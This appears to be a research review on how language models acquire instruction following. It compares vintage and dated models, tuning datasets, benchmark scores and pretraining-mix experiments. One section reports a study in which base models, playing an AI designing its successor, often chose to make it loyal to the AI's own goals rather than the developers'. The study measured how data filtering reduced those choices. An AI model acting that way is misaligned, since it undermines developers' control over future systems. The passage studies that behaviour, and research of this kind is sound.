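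This rule blocks the most obvious chatbot phrases. "Great question!" fails unless the page contains both "great" and "question", and a numbered list fails unless the page contains the numerals. But the rule doesn't restrict word order, so a response could use only old words and still have a modern assistant's directness. If the page is about keeping hens, "First give the hens clean water, then let them out" could pass even if the page gave the same advice in a long, rambling anecdote.

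Luo and colleagues built two datasets this way. The first, History-LIMA, has 1,000 single exchanges. A judge model ranked candidate responses by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and Claude Opus then wrote an instruction for each one chosen. People checked the instructions for anachronisms.

They added 30 longer dialogues, as LIMA did. Fifteen come from catechisms and literary exchanges by authors such as Lucian and Dickens. The other fifteen come from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, and their assistant turns are the least altered human answers in the set because they are copied word for word from the speeches.

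For the second dataset, History-SelfInstruct, Luo and colleagues reversed the usual order and generated questions from answers. They trained a copy of TypewriterLM to do this, using the History-LIMA pairs as examples, and then used it to write questions for a large collection of constrained responses. A judge model removed incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860.

Having a vintage model write the requests keeps most modern wording out of them. But response tuning works nearly as well without any requests, so cleaning them probably matters less than cleaning the answers, which a generator wrote under the word-level rule.

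### Scores close to those of untuned models

Many AlpacaEval prompts require knowledge of the modern world, so Luo and colleagues kept only the 376 of 805 prompts that a model from 1913 could plausibly answer. They used GPT-4o mini to judge TypewriterLM's responses against those of GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1900. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons after tuning on History-LIMA and 42.0% after tuning on History-SelfInstruct.

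If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the first version is roughly level with GPT-1900 and the second loses. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that constrained tuning can preserve instruction following, since GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model wrote freely. The model card for one version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, lists 32,489 conversations.

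But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and a larger corpus, and its base version does better on school science questions, with 43% correct against 37% on the easier set. Its tuned version only ties with GPT-1900, so it may have lost some ability in tuning, though the judge's preference for a modern register could explain the result equally well. A win rate against another weak model also doesn't show how well either one follows instructions.

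Luo and colleagues kept 263 of IFEval's 541 prompts. By the strict measure, GPT-1900 followed 15.4% of individual instructions, and talkie followed 22.6% after all three stages of tuning. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of the test's four measures. The History-SelfInstruct version did significantly worse than talkie on one measure, and the History-LIMA version on all four. Luo and colleagues conclude that TypewriterLM follows instructions roughly as well as existing vintage models.

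That is accurate, but it means less than it appears to, because untuned models also pass some of these tests by luck. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested three small base models with no instruction tuning on the full set of prompts. GPT-2 XL followed every instruction in 15.0% of prompts, Pythia 1B in 16.8% and OPT 1.3B in 17.6%. This measure is usually lower than the share of individual instructions followed.

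GPT-1900, at 15.4% on the easier measure, seems to do no better than an untuned model, and talkie may score no higher. TypewriterLM is probably at that level too. In a third-party listing of results from an earlier version of the paper, *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text*, it passes 11.7% of prompts even under the loose rules. If all these models score close to an untuned model, their scores will be similar whether or not their tuning worked.

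The comparison with untuned models is rough, since the 263 prompts may be easier or harder than the rest. Luo and colleagues report results only for tuned models. Results for the base versions of talkie and TypewriterLM on the same prompts would have allowed a direct comparison. With only 263 prompts, their tests would also miss most differences smaller than about 6 points.

One reason to think the scores underrate vintage models is that Luo and colleagues filtered the IFEval prompts for topic but left them in modern English. In another test, they rewrote 2,048 commonsense questions as if for readers before 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and GPT-1900's from 32.3% to 36.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Vintage models might also follow a few more instructions if the wording were closer to the English they were trained on.

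The second reason applies only to the History-LIMA version. Fifteen passes through its 1,030 examples seem to have damaged the model. Its prediction error on descriptions of events from before 1913 rose from 1.24 to 1.96 bits per byte, while the History-SelfInstruct version, tuned in a single pass, stayed at 1.23. Gentler tuning on the same examples might have worked better.

### Better evidence from questions about history

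The same paper includes a test that its authors designed to detect leaks from after the cutoff, and it says more about instruction following than IFEval does. Each question names a historical event and asks the model whether it knows of it and, if so, to explain what it was and give the year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compares the answer with the known facts. The strict score requires the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed score requires only the detail. These are the results for events before each model's cutoff:

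| Model | Strict, before tuning | Strict, after tuning | Relaxed, before tuning | Relaxed, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 2.9% | 34.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, History-LIMA | 0.9% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, History-SelfInstruct | 0.9% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 20.3% |

The tuning more than tripled the number of questions TypewriterLM answered with something correct and relevant. A thousand examples on assorted subjects are very unlikely to have taught it about dozens of additional events, so the base model probably already had the information but seldom used it to answer.

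On events after the cutoff, the History-LIMA version got a relaxed score of only 0.3%, so fluent guessing rarely earned credit. This helps answer the possible objection that a tuned model writes more confident prose, which gives a lenient judge more to approve of.

This is good evidence that a model with no web text in its pretraining can learn to answer direct questions from a small set of examples written in old language. The ability is modest, since answering a question about the Crimean War is easier than writing a letter in under 200 words that never mentions money. The results for talkie are much better, but they were measured after two stages that used Claude, and nobody has reported how much of the gain was already present after the first stage.

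Smaller vintage models can do much less. Mr. Chatterbox, a 340-million-parameter chat model trained on 2.93 billion tokens of Victorian text, passed the strict test on one of 492 events (0.2%). After trying it, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) nonetheless thought it a promising start for models built entirely on public-domain text.

An outside test of talkie points to the same weakness with complicated requests. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the tuned version of talkie did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at writing passages that fit a historical context. But it had trouble with fill-in-the-blank questions, on which recent reasoning models score over 90%, and often failed to understand complex questions.

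### DatedGPT and the years around ChatGPT

The text used to train vintage models differs from modern training text in almost every way, including spelling, subject matter and scan quality. A series of models that differ only in their cutoff year is easier to interpret. Yan and colleagues trained twelve such models, called DatedGPT, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using only pages that a crawler had collected by the cutoff.

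They then tuned each model on about 60,000 question-answer pairs made from that year's documents. Qwen3-4B rated the documents for quality, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 chatbot model, turned the best ones into pairs. Each pair could use only content from its source document and a fixed set of function words, a constraint similar to the one for TypewriterLM.

The main results give IFEval scores of 34.9%, 33.8% and 35.3% for the tuned models of 2013, 2017 and 2024. An appendix covers every year, with slightly different figures for the first two. All scores are the share of prompts with every instruction followed, under the strict rules:

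| Cutoff | Base model, with five examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 17.6% | 34.2% |
| 2014 | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| 2015 | 14.4% | 34.8% |
| 2016 | 12.6% | 32.5% |
| 2017 | 19.8% | 34.0% |
| 2018 | 15.7% | 30.7% |
| 2019 | 14.6% | 34.0% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 32.5% |
| 2021 | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| 2022 | 15.7% | 35.9% |
| 2023 | 13.9% | 33.8% |
| 2024 | 12.8% | 35.3% |

Neither column shows a clear change after ChatGPT's release. The tuned models average 33.2% for the cutoffs from 2013 to 2021 and 34.6% for 2023 and 2024, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The base models average 15.0% and 13.4% for the same periods. Their scores are all near the floor set by GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so five examples produced little instruction following at any cutoff.

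Tuning roughly doubled the score regardless of the pretraining cutoff. A model pretrained on web pages from 2013 or earlier could therefore learn to follow checkable instructions as well as one pretrained on pages from 2024. At this model size and with this tuning, learning to do so did not require chatbot text in the pretraining data.

At the rough estimate of 0.01% for Dolma, 100 billion tokens would include about 10 million tokens of transcripts, and many pages collected in 2024 had been online for years. DatedGPT therefore probably tests only a tiny amount of transcript text, so it remains unclear whether a larger amount would have helped.

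The tuning was also much heavier than LIMA's, with three passes through sixty times as many examples. As in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that much tuning could hide a real difference between the base models. Tuning on fewer examples, say a thousand pairs, would show any such difference more clearly.

The left-hand column is also hard to interpret because examples in the prompt, which usually help a base model, can lower scores on this test. SmolLM 1.7B, which is already instruction-tuned, fell from 15.5% without examples to 4.6% with five, and TinyLlama fell from 14.8% to 3.1%. Perhaps the models copied features of the examples that broke the new instructions. Yan and colleagues do not report scores without examples for the DatedGPT base models, although those are the scores that chatbot transcripts would be most likely to affect.

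### What changes when the tuning data changes

Yan and colleagues also took the base models of two other dated series and tuned them on the DatedGPT pairs. One was the PIT series, short for "point in time", from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* by Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu. These models have up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The other was ChronoGPT, a smaller series for use in finance research. The table gives IFEval scores for the latest models of each, by the same strict measure as before:

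| Base model | Tuned by its own developers | Tuned on DatedGPT's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT 2024 | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| PIT 2024 | 19.2% | 30.1% |
| DatedGPT 2024 | 35.3% | 35.3% |

Changing the tuning data raised PIT's score by 11 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores across DatedGPT's twelve cutoff years. One likely reason is that the DatedGPT pairs include a category for following formats. Yan and colleagues found suitable documents for this category with a classifier trained on 300,000 responses to instructions about format, so these pairs may teach much the same skill that IFEval measures.

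When a judge compared the 2024 models' responses in an AlpacaEval-style test, DatedGPT won 46.6% of comparisons with PIT's original tuned version and lost 52.9%. But on IFEval, where a program checks the responses, DatedGPT scored almost twice as high as PIT. Feuer and Hegde also got conflicting results from a judge and a program.

The PIT result also suggests that a lack of computation is not the main reason vintage models such as talkie and TypewriterLM score poorly. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, DatedGPT took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations to pretrain, roughly an eighth of TypewriterLM's 6 × 10²¹. Yet the 2013 model passed about 34% of IFEval prompts, while talkie followed less than a quarter of individual instructions.

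Vintage models may score low on IFEval because old text contains less that resembles modern requests. But recipes and parliamentary speeches also give a model little practice in counting words or including keywords, and a different tuning set changed PIT's score by half. The low score should not count as evidence that old human writing lacks something essential until someone tunes a vintage model on examples that require these skills.

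### ChronoGPT-Instruct and the gains before 2011

ChronoGPT goes back further, with a first model that has a cutoff of 1999. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tuned models with different cutoff years on the same examples, so the tuning data cannot explain differences between them. An automatic judge compared their responses with those of Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat, using AlpacaEval's correction for length.

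| Cutoff | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.59% |
| 2005 | 13.19% |
| 2010 | 16.21% |
| 2024 | 16.79% |

He and colleagues describe a steady improvement with more recent data. However, 3.6 points of the 4.2-point gain came by 2010. The remaining 0.6 is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate, which is a little over 1 point. If transcripts from 2023 and 2024 had made a large difference, the last model should have scored clearly higher than the one from 2010.

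The earlier gain may come from the growth of forums and question sites after 2005, which fits the dates, but it could also come from additional training. The developers trained the 1999 model on 7 billion tokens, repeated several times, and produced the later models by continuing with newer text. Each later model had therefore been trained on more text of every kind than the one before it. The later models also had lower prediction error on held-out tuning examples, as one would expect from more training.

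The low win rates have a similar cause. He and colleagues point out that the Qwen model's pretraining used about 31 times as many tokens. They also used more than 425,000 tuning examples, which makes a difference in pretraining even less likely to show than with DatedGPT's tuning.

### How modern models return through the tuning

Developers of models trained only on text from before a cutoff date worry mainly about later facts getting into the training data, and their precautions target those facts. For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each tuning example and reject it if it referred to anything that appeared or became important after 1999. They kept only the examples that it passed with the highest possible confidence. Their instructions listed GPT models as a sign of modern content, so GPT-4.1 would probably have rejected an example containing a line such as "as an AI language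 model".

But about 357,000 of the surviving examples came from the Tülu 3 mixture, whose answers were mostly written by chatbots, and another 67,000 were generated with GPT-3. A conversation about Roman history can pass the screen for 1999 even if an AI assistant wrote the answers. ChronoGPT-Instruct 1999 was therefore tuned largely on text from models related to ChatGPT, even though it has no information about ChatGPT itself.

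The other projects kept out more, though each left some way in:

| Tuning data | Requests | Answers | Selection or judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, first stage | drawn from old reference books | drawn from old reference books | none reported |
| talkie, second stage | synthetic | talkie | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| talkie, third stage | Claude Opus 4.6, in conversation with talkie | talkie | only the better conversations kept |
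| History-LIMA | mostly Claude Opus | mostly composed under the word-level rule | a judge model, then people |
| History-SelfInstruct | TypewriterLM | composed under the word-level rule | a judge model |
| DatedGPT | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, under a similar rule | Qwen3-4B |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | mixed | largely GPT-3 and chatbots | GPT-4.1 |

Restricting answers to words from an old source removes much of a chatbot's register but not its form. An answer written entirely in words from an 1880 farming manual can still begin at once, stay on the subject, cover what the reader needs and then stop. These habits are much of what separates an assistant from a base model that drifts into writing more questions. The restriction also doesn't guarantee that the content comes from the source, because old words in a new order can form a claim that the source never made.

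Selection by a modern model has a subtler effect. If the model picks the best 1,000 answers from a large pool, the set could lean towards what a chatbot would write even if people wrote every answer, as with filtered web pages. The smaller talkie model's listicles show how far this kind of selection can shift a model's writing when it continues throughout a stage of training.

Modern text that leaks into the pretraining data is a separate and, for this question, smaller problem. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives. Library catalogs can list every volume of a series under the year the series began, which for this journal was 1789.

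Careful cleaning does not remove all later text from a corpus. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) built a corpus of Chinese books from before 1840, then searched it for later text using signs that the cleaning rules had not used. The search found prefaces from 1914 and 1921 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. None of the tests on the trained model had revealed this material, so a model that seems ignorant of later events may still have been trained on later text.

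Old legislative journals contain no chatbot conversations, and a footnote from 1924 is still human writing. The more serious risk to provenance is transcription. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages are more accurate than older software but tend to insert modern facts. A corpus transcribed that way would be partly written by a language model, even if every scanned page dated from 1890. The researchers are developing their own system, trained for historical text, to avoid this.

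They also hope to replace Claude with vintage base models as judges. This may be practical, since even untuned Llama 2 usually ranked a fitting answer above an irrelevant one in the test by Hewitt and colleagues. A vintage model with the same ability could at least reject irrelevant answers, and it would not favor listicles. It would judge finer points poorly and might prefer the long-winded answers of its own period, but any resulting instruction following would owe much less to modern chatbots.

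## What happens when question-and-answer or instruction text is added to pretraining or taken out?

Small base models respond better to users when their pretraining text consists of realistic requests with answers. Taking instruction data out sharply lowers benchmark scores, but those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, maths and code. We found no study that removes human question-and-answer text and assistant transcripts separately. The closest experiments vary the mix of web formats, the amount of purpose-made instruction data or the amount of writing about AI.

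Unlike comparisons of older and newer models, most of these experiments change the text while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### More forums, FAQs and tutorials

Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by format, then looked for the mix of formats that trains the best model. They trained 512 tiny models on random mixes, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the mix, and used it to find the mix with the best predicted performance. The tests were MMLU and HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. They capped each format at 6.5 times its natural share.

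| Format | Natural share | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | Best mix for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| FAQ | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Forum text helps with MMLU. Tutorials help with HellaSwag, probably because many HellaSwag passages come from wikiHow. The share of audio transcripts, which are often pure conversation, falls by more than half in every mix.

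Wettig and colleagues then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. The mix for both tests raised average accuracy on nine knowledge and commonsense tests from 51.6% to 53.4%. This gain cannot be attributed to forums and tutorials alone, because the same mix also raised the share of academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9% and halved the share of product pages.

Another of their experiments was closer to simply adding conversation. They copied the DCLM filter's mix of formats, which had a larger share of forums, FAQs and transcripts, but drew pages at random within each format. The average rose only to 52.0%, compared with 55.1% for the filter itself. Most of the filter's benefit therefore came from the pages it selected within each format, and little from the larger share of conversation.

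*BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, tested conversation more directly. It counted four of Wettig and colleagues' formats as conversation (forums, FAQs, customer support and audio transcripts), and together these made up 3.67% of its web corpus. The study raised this share to 10%, 20% and 50%, filled the rest with randomly chosen web text, and trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 14 benchmark tasks improved modestly, and each further increase in the share helped less.

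Human conversation thus seems to do little for benchmark accuracy, but these tests could easily miss an effect on whether a model answers at all. Wettig and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, and the *BeyondWeb* scores average results with five examples and with none. A model can infer from worked examples that an answer comes next, so a larger share of forum text in pretraining would add little.

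A rough calculation shows how large the hidden effect could be. Suppose that a fraction s of documents answer the requests they contain, that the rest never do, and that a given request is equally likely in both kinds. The odds that a model answers a bare request are then

s / (1 − s)

Raising s from 3.67% to 50% multiplies these odds by about 26. The untuned models that An and colleagues tested gave acceptable responses about 5% of the time, and a 26-fold increase in the odds would raise that to 58%. The assumptions are generous, since many forum questions get useless replies. Still, even a 2.6-fold increase would raise the rate to about 12%, which a test with bare requests could detect, but both studies measured benchmark accuracy instead.

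### Turning documents into requests and answers

A web page on keeping medical records can contain the guidelines a doctor wants for writing a note, but not a request for them. Two projects use a model to write the missing request. Both compare models trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the added text replaces ordinary web text.

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) tuned Mistral 7B on existing datasets that pair passages with questions or other tasks. Given a web page, the tuned model writes about five requests and their answers, which the team placed after the page in the training text. They did this for 40 million of the 200 million pages in a corpus of about 100 billion tokens. The pairs totaled about 10 billion tokens.

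They pretrained models of two sizes on this text. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and commonsense rose from 45.1% to 46.6% for the 500-million-parameter model and from 48.6% to 49.7% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A control at the smaller size, which mixed in only the datasets used to tune Mistral, scored 44.4%, below the 45.1% baseline. That drop comes entirely from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test that Wettig and colleagues left out of their averages because they considered it unreliable. BoolQ also accounts for a third of the smaller model's gain.

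Cheng and colleagues then gave the 500-million-parameter models ordinary instruction tuning and tracked their MMLU scores during tuning. The model whose pretraining included instructions soon scored higher. The researchers suggest that it learned faster because its pretraining resembled the tuning. That is plausible, but MMLU uses multiple-choice questions about facts, so it cannot show whether the model got better at doing what users ask.

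Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, did test open-ended requests. Their method also takes much more of its text from people:

1. They collect about 18 million queries that people typed into search engines, forums and chatbots. A small model replaces the specifics with labeled blanks, giving templates such as "what effects does [a medical condition] have?"
2. A second model matches each web document with templates that the document could both fill in and answer.
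3. A third model fills the blanks and marks the passage that answers the request. It may add a few words at the start, but at least 80% of the answer must come straight from the document.
4. A judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with a 4 or 5 stay in.

In one example, the document is a mailing-list argument between people with diabetes about how often to floss. The request becomes "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer copies one subscriber's post, including the misspelling "accompied". The result is structured like an assistant's answer but keeps much of a forum's register.

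| | *Instruction Pre-Training* | *FineInstructions* |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the request | a tuned Mistral 7B | people, with a model filling in the specifics |
| Who writes the answer | the same model | mostly whoever wrote the document |
| What happens to the document | it stays, with the pairs after it | the pairs replace it |
| Documents converted | one in five | all |

Chatbots still have some influence on *FineInstructions*. Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot model, produced the examples used to train the smaller models to make templates and pick out answers. About 15% of the finished requests come from templates based on what people asked chatbots. Half of the requests come from GooAQ, a collection of search questions, and 27% from Reddit.

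Patel and colleagues pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on only these pairs and compared them with models trained on the original documents or on other rewritten versions. They used two corpora, one of 23 billion tokens, repeated four times in training, and one of 300 billion, used once, and did not tune the models afterward. GPT-5 mini graded the answers on MixEval, which mostly tests knowledge, and on MT-Bench-101, which uses realistic requests and is scored out of 10. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the *FineInstructions* model's answers on AlpacaEval.

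| Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | *FineInstructions* wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 17.8% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| *Instruction Pre-Training* | 19.8% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| *FineInstructions* | 31.7% | 2.8 | |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Documents with model-written questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
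| Mixture of rewriting tasks (Nemotron-CC) | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| *FineInstructions* | 33.0% | 3.9 | |

This is the best evidence that changing the form of pretraining text, while keeping most of the answers in people's words, improves a base model's responses. The judges' preference for chatbot style is less likely than usual to have skewed the result, because the model learned to answer from text copied from the web.

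The test format also favors *FineInstructions* over training on ordinary documents. Each request followed the label "Instruction:" and the model continued after "Answer:", exactly the layout the *FineInstructions* models had seen throughout training. Patel and colleagues reply that the other rewriting methods also train on requests and answers, but that does not address the disadvantage for models trained on the original documents.

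Yet the researchers found that nearly all the models answered in a reasonable format, including those trained on original documents. Two labels were apparently enough to get a 1.8-billion-parameter model to reply. So the new training text probably improved the content of the replies more than it made the models likely to reply. Testing the models without labels would show whether it also made them more likely to reply.

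The results for the model-written questions are a reason not to credit the question-and-answer format alone. Training on them raised a model's MixEval score by 3 points. But on open-ended requests, that model did slightly worse on MT-Bench-101 than the one trained on the original documents, and it lost to *FineInstructions* more often. Patel and colleagues point out that such questions cover a narrow range of academic tasks and often make sense only alongside the source document, as with "What club does Helen like?" Practice on them may teach a model to give short factual answers, which don't help much when someone wants advice.

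The model trained on the larger corpus's original documents also scored much higher on MT-Bench-101 than the one trained on the smaller corpus's originals, 3.5 against 1.9. That difference is wider than any gap between training methods on the same corpus. More and better-chosen web text can therefore improve responses even if nobody adds instructions. Patel and colleagues did not set out to explain the difference, and the larger corpus may have contained more forums or more chatbot text.

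### Pretraining on chat alone

Some developers have dropped ordinary text altogether. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models small enough for a smartwatch. The watch immediately shows the first four to eight words of a reply, and a large model on a remote server writes the rest.

The models have between 8.8 and 29.5 million parameters. They were pretrained on 1.485 billion tokens of chat from UltraChat and two similar collections, all originally made for instruction tuning, and then tuned on another 323 million tokens of instructions and responses. GPT-4o rated the openings for relevance, correctness and other qualities, under instructions not to penalize them for being short. The larger versions beat some instruction-tuned models with 124 to 256 million parameters, but SmolLM2, with 135 million, did better than all of them. The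 large model corrected at most 8.4% of the openings when it took over.

A model can therefore learn to begin a suitable reply without reading any forums or ordinary web pages. However, writing the first six words of a sensible answer about fixing a bicycle takes far less knowledge than writing the rest. The comparison models also came from other developers and differed in size, training text and tuning. The experiment shows that chat text can teach this small skill, but it doesn't show whether forum threads would have taught it equally well.

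### Taking instruction data out

Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, released two models that differ only in whether they were trained on instruction data. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that both have 1.9 billion parameters and were trained on 2.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. The standard model's last 400 billion tokens include some instruction data. The other model, Pure, was trained only on what the researchers call natural text, with instruction-like material filtered out.

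| Test | Pure | With instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.6 | 28.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.2 | 18.9 |

The gaps are very large for a change confined to the last seventh of training, and they are suspiciously uneven. Instruction data added 6 points on MMLU but 18 on HellaSwag, where this small model outscored Llama 2 13B. Li and colleagues themselves say instruction data inflates benchmark scores. Their result looks much like the advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer base models, which almost disappeared once every model had been trained on the same kind of question. The Bilibili team tested instruction following only in its chat models, so this comparison doesn't show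 whether Pure is worse at doing what people ask.

It also does not measure the effect of human dialogue, because "natural text" suggests that forum threads stayed in Pure's corpus. Li and colleagues credit a large quantity of selected forum text with making their chat model engaging to talk to, but they offer this as an explanation, not the result of a comparison.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), a study of a corpus built mainly from permissively licensed text, removed web pages and instruction data in turn, in training runs on a scale of 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the full mix scored 47% on GSM8K, a maths test. The score fell to 41% without web pages and to 3% without instruction data. But the instruction data also included the mathematics and worked reasoning, and a model that had seen hardly any maths would fail the test however well it understood requests.

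Question-and-answer text can also raise knowledge scores by changing what a model learns from other documents. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 and on questions that a language model had written about the articles. The model answered 30.3% of the test questions correctly when it trained on the articles first and practiced on questions about other films last. When the practice questions came first, their best version reached 48.1%. They think that learning how facts are asked about helps the model store new facts in a more usable form.

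If adding questions and answers to pretraining data raises a benchmark score, the model may have learned the test's format, learned more facts or become more likely to answer. Only the last change is directly relevant to where instruction following comes from.

In the same experiment, Llama 2 had trouble keeping to a question-and-answer format after several passes of training on plain encyclopedia articles. Jiang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just 64 question-answer pairs. The question-and-answer habit is therefore probably quite shallow, and it may depend heavily on the text the model was trained on last.

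### Taking out discussion of AI

The largest of these removal experiments took out writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

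For one model, a blocklist removed every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". This cut 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Randomly chosen repeats of the remaining documents replaced the removed text, so the model trained on the same number of tokens as the other model.

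The base models then played an AI facing a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. On the first set of questions, the model trained on everything chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, based on a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. When these documents made up about 1% of otherwise unfiltered text, the rate on the first set fell to 9%.

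After tuning both models identically, Tice and colleagues also measured their instruction following. The unfiltered model scored 62% on IFEval and the filtered one 61%, a gap well within the margin of error.

The experiment's filter targeted, in Šekrst's terms, text about machines that talk rather than a machine's own speech, so the result does not show that chatbot text is unimportant. The blocklist would catch a posted conversation in which someone asks a chatbot about OpenAI but miss one about omelettes. It would probably miss most transcripts, since the phrase counts rarely caught chatbots mentioning what they are.

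The filter was also deliberately broad and removed plenty of text that had little to do with AI. One deleted document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on professional networking and ends with a question about the course's name, followed by the answer. The filter therefore removed some ordinary question-and-answer text along with the discussion of AI, though nobody has counted how much.

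As with DatedGPT, heavy tuning may have hidden a difference. The model was tuned on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This did not remove every difference, though. Even when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the tuned version of the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems.

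Each of these runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, over a hundred times as much as training one of Wettig and colleagues' larger models. Tice and colleagues therefore did only one run per condition, so the size of chance differences between runs is unknown.

Their results on timing may be the most relevant to transcripts. In one version, they left the original training unchanged and added a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from documents about well-behaved AI systems. After tuning, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about eleven times as much of this material, spread throughout its training.

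A small amount of targeted text at the end of training had nearly as much effect as a large amount spread throughout it. If the same holds for assistant transcripts, the 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data in Olmo 3's midtraining could shape the model's behavior more than all the chatbot conversations its developers accidentally scraped from the web.

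## How should an experiment separate the two sources?

An experiment can separate the two sources by training four versions of one model: with both sources, with each one alone, and with neither. The safest starting point is text that predates ChatGPT, with transcripts added. Training each version three times at the size of the DatedGPT models would take about 24,000 GPU-hours. The hardest step is removing human question-and-answer text, because a filter that removes 95% of it still leaves over 300 times as much text as LIMA used for tuning.

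### Four scores and what to subtract

Let Y be a model's score on a test of instruction following. Its first subscript is 1 if the training text includes human question-and-answer text and 0 if it doesn't. Its second subscript is 1 if the training text includes assistant transcripts and 0 if it doesn't.

| | No transcripts | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human question-and-answer text removed | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
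| Human question-and-answer text kept | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

Three differences then answer the main questions:

effect of human text alone = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

effect of transcripts alone = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The interaction is zero if the effects of the two sources add up. It is negative if the sources overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful, and positive if each works better with the other.

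Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the score is the percentage of bare requests that a model makes a reasonable attempt to answer.

| Invented scores | No transcripts | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human question-and-answer text removed | 10 | 60 |
| Human question-and-answer text kept | 60 | 62 |

Either source alone adds 50 points, raising the score from 10 to 60. But a team that started with both and removed only the transcripts would see the score fall from 62 to 60, and might conclude that transcripts hardly matter. Removing only the forums and FAQs would cause the same small drop, and the team could wrongly dismiss human dialogue too. The interaction is 62 − 60 − 60 + 10 = −48, and calculating it requires training a model with neither source.

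The teams could also make the opposite mistake. If the invented scores were 10 with neither source, 12 with either one alone and 60 with both, removing either source would lower the score by 48 points, and each team would think it had found the whole explanation.

A test that is too easy or too hard for the models can also create a negative interaction. If no model of this size could score above 62 however it was trained, two sources that each raise the score by 50 points alone could not raise it by 100 together. The test therefore needs some requests that even the best of the four models fails.

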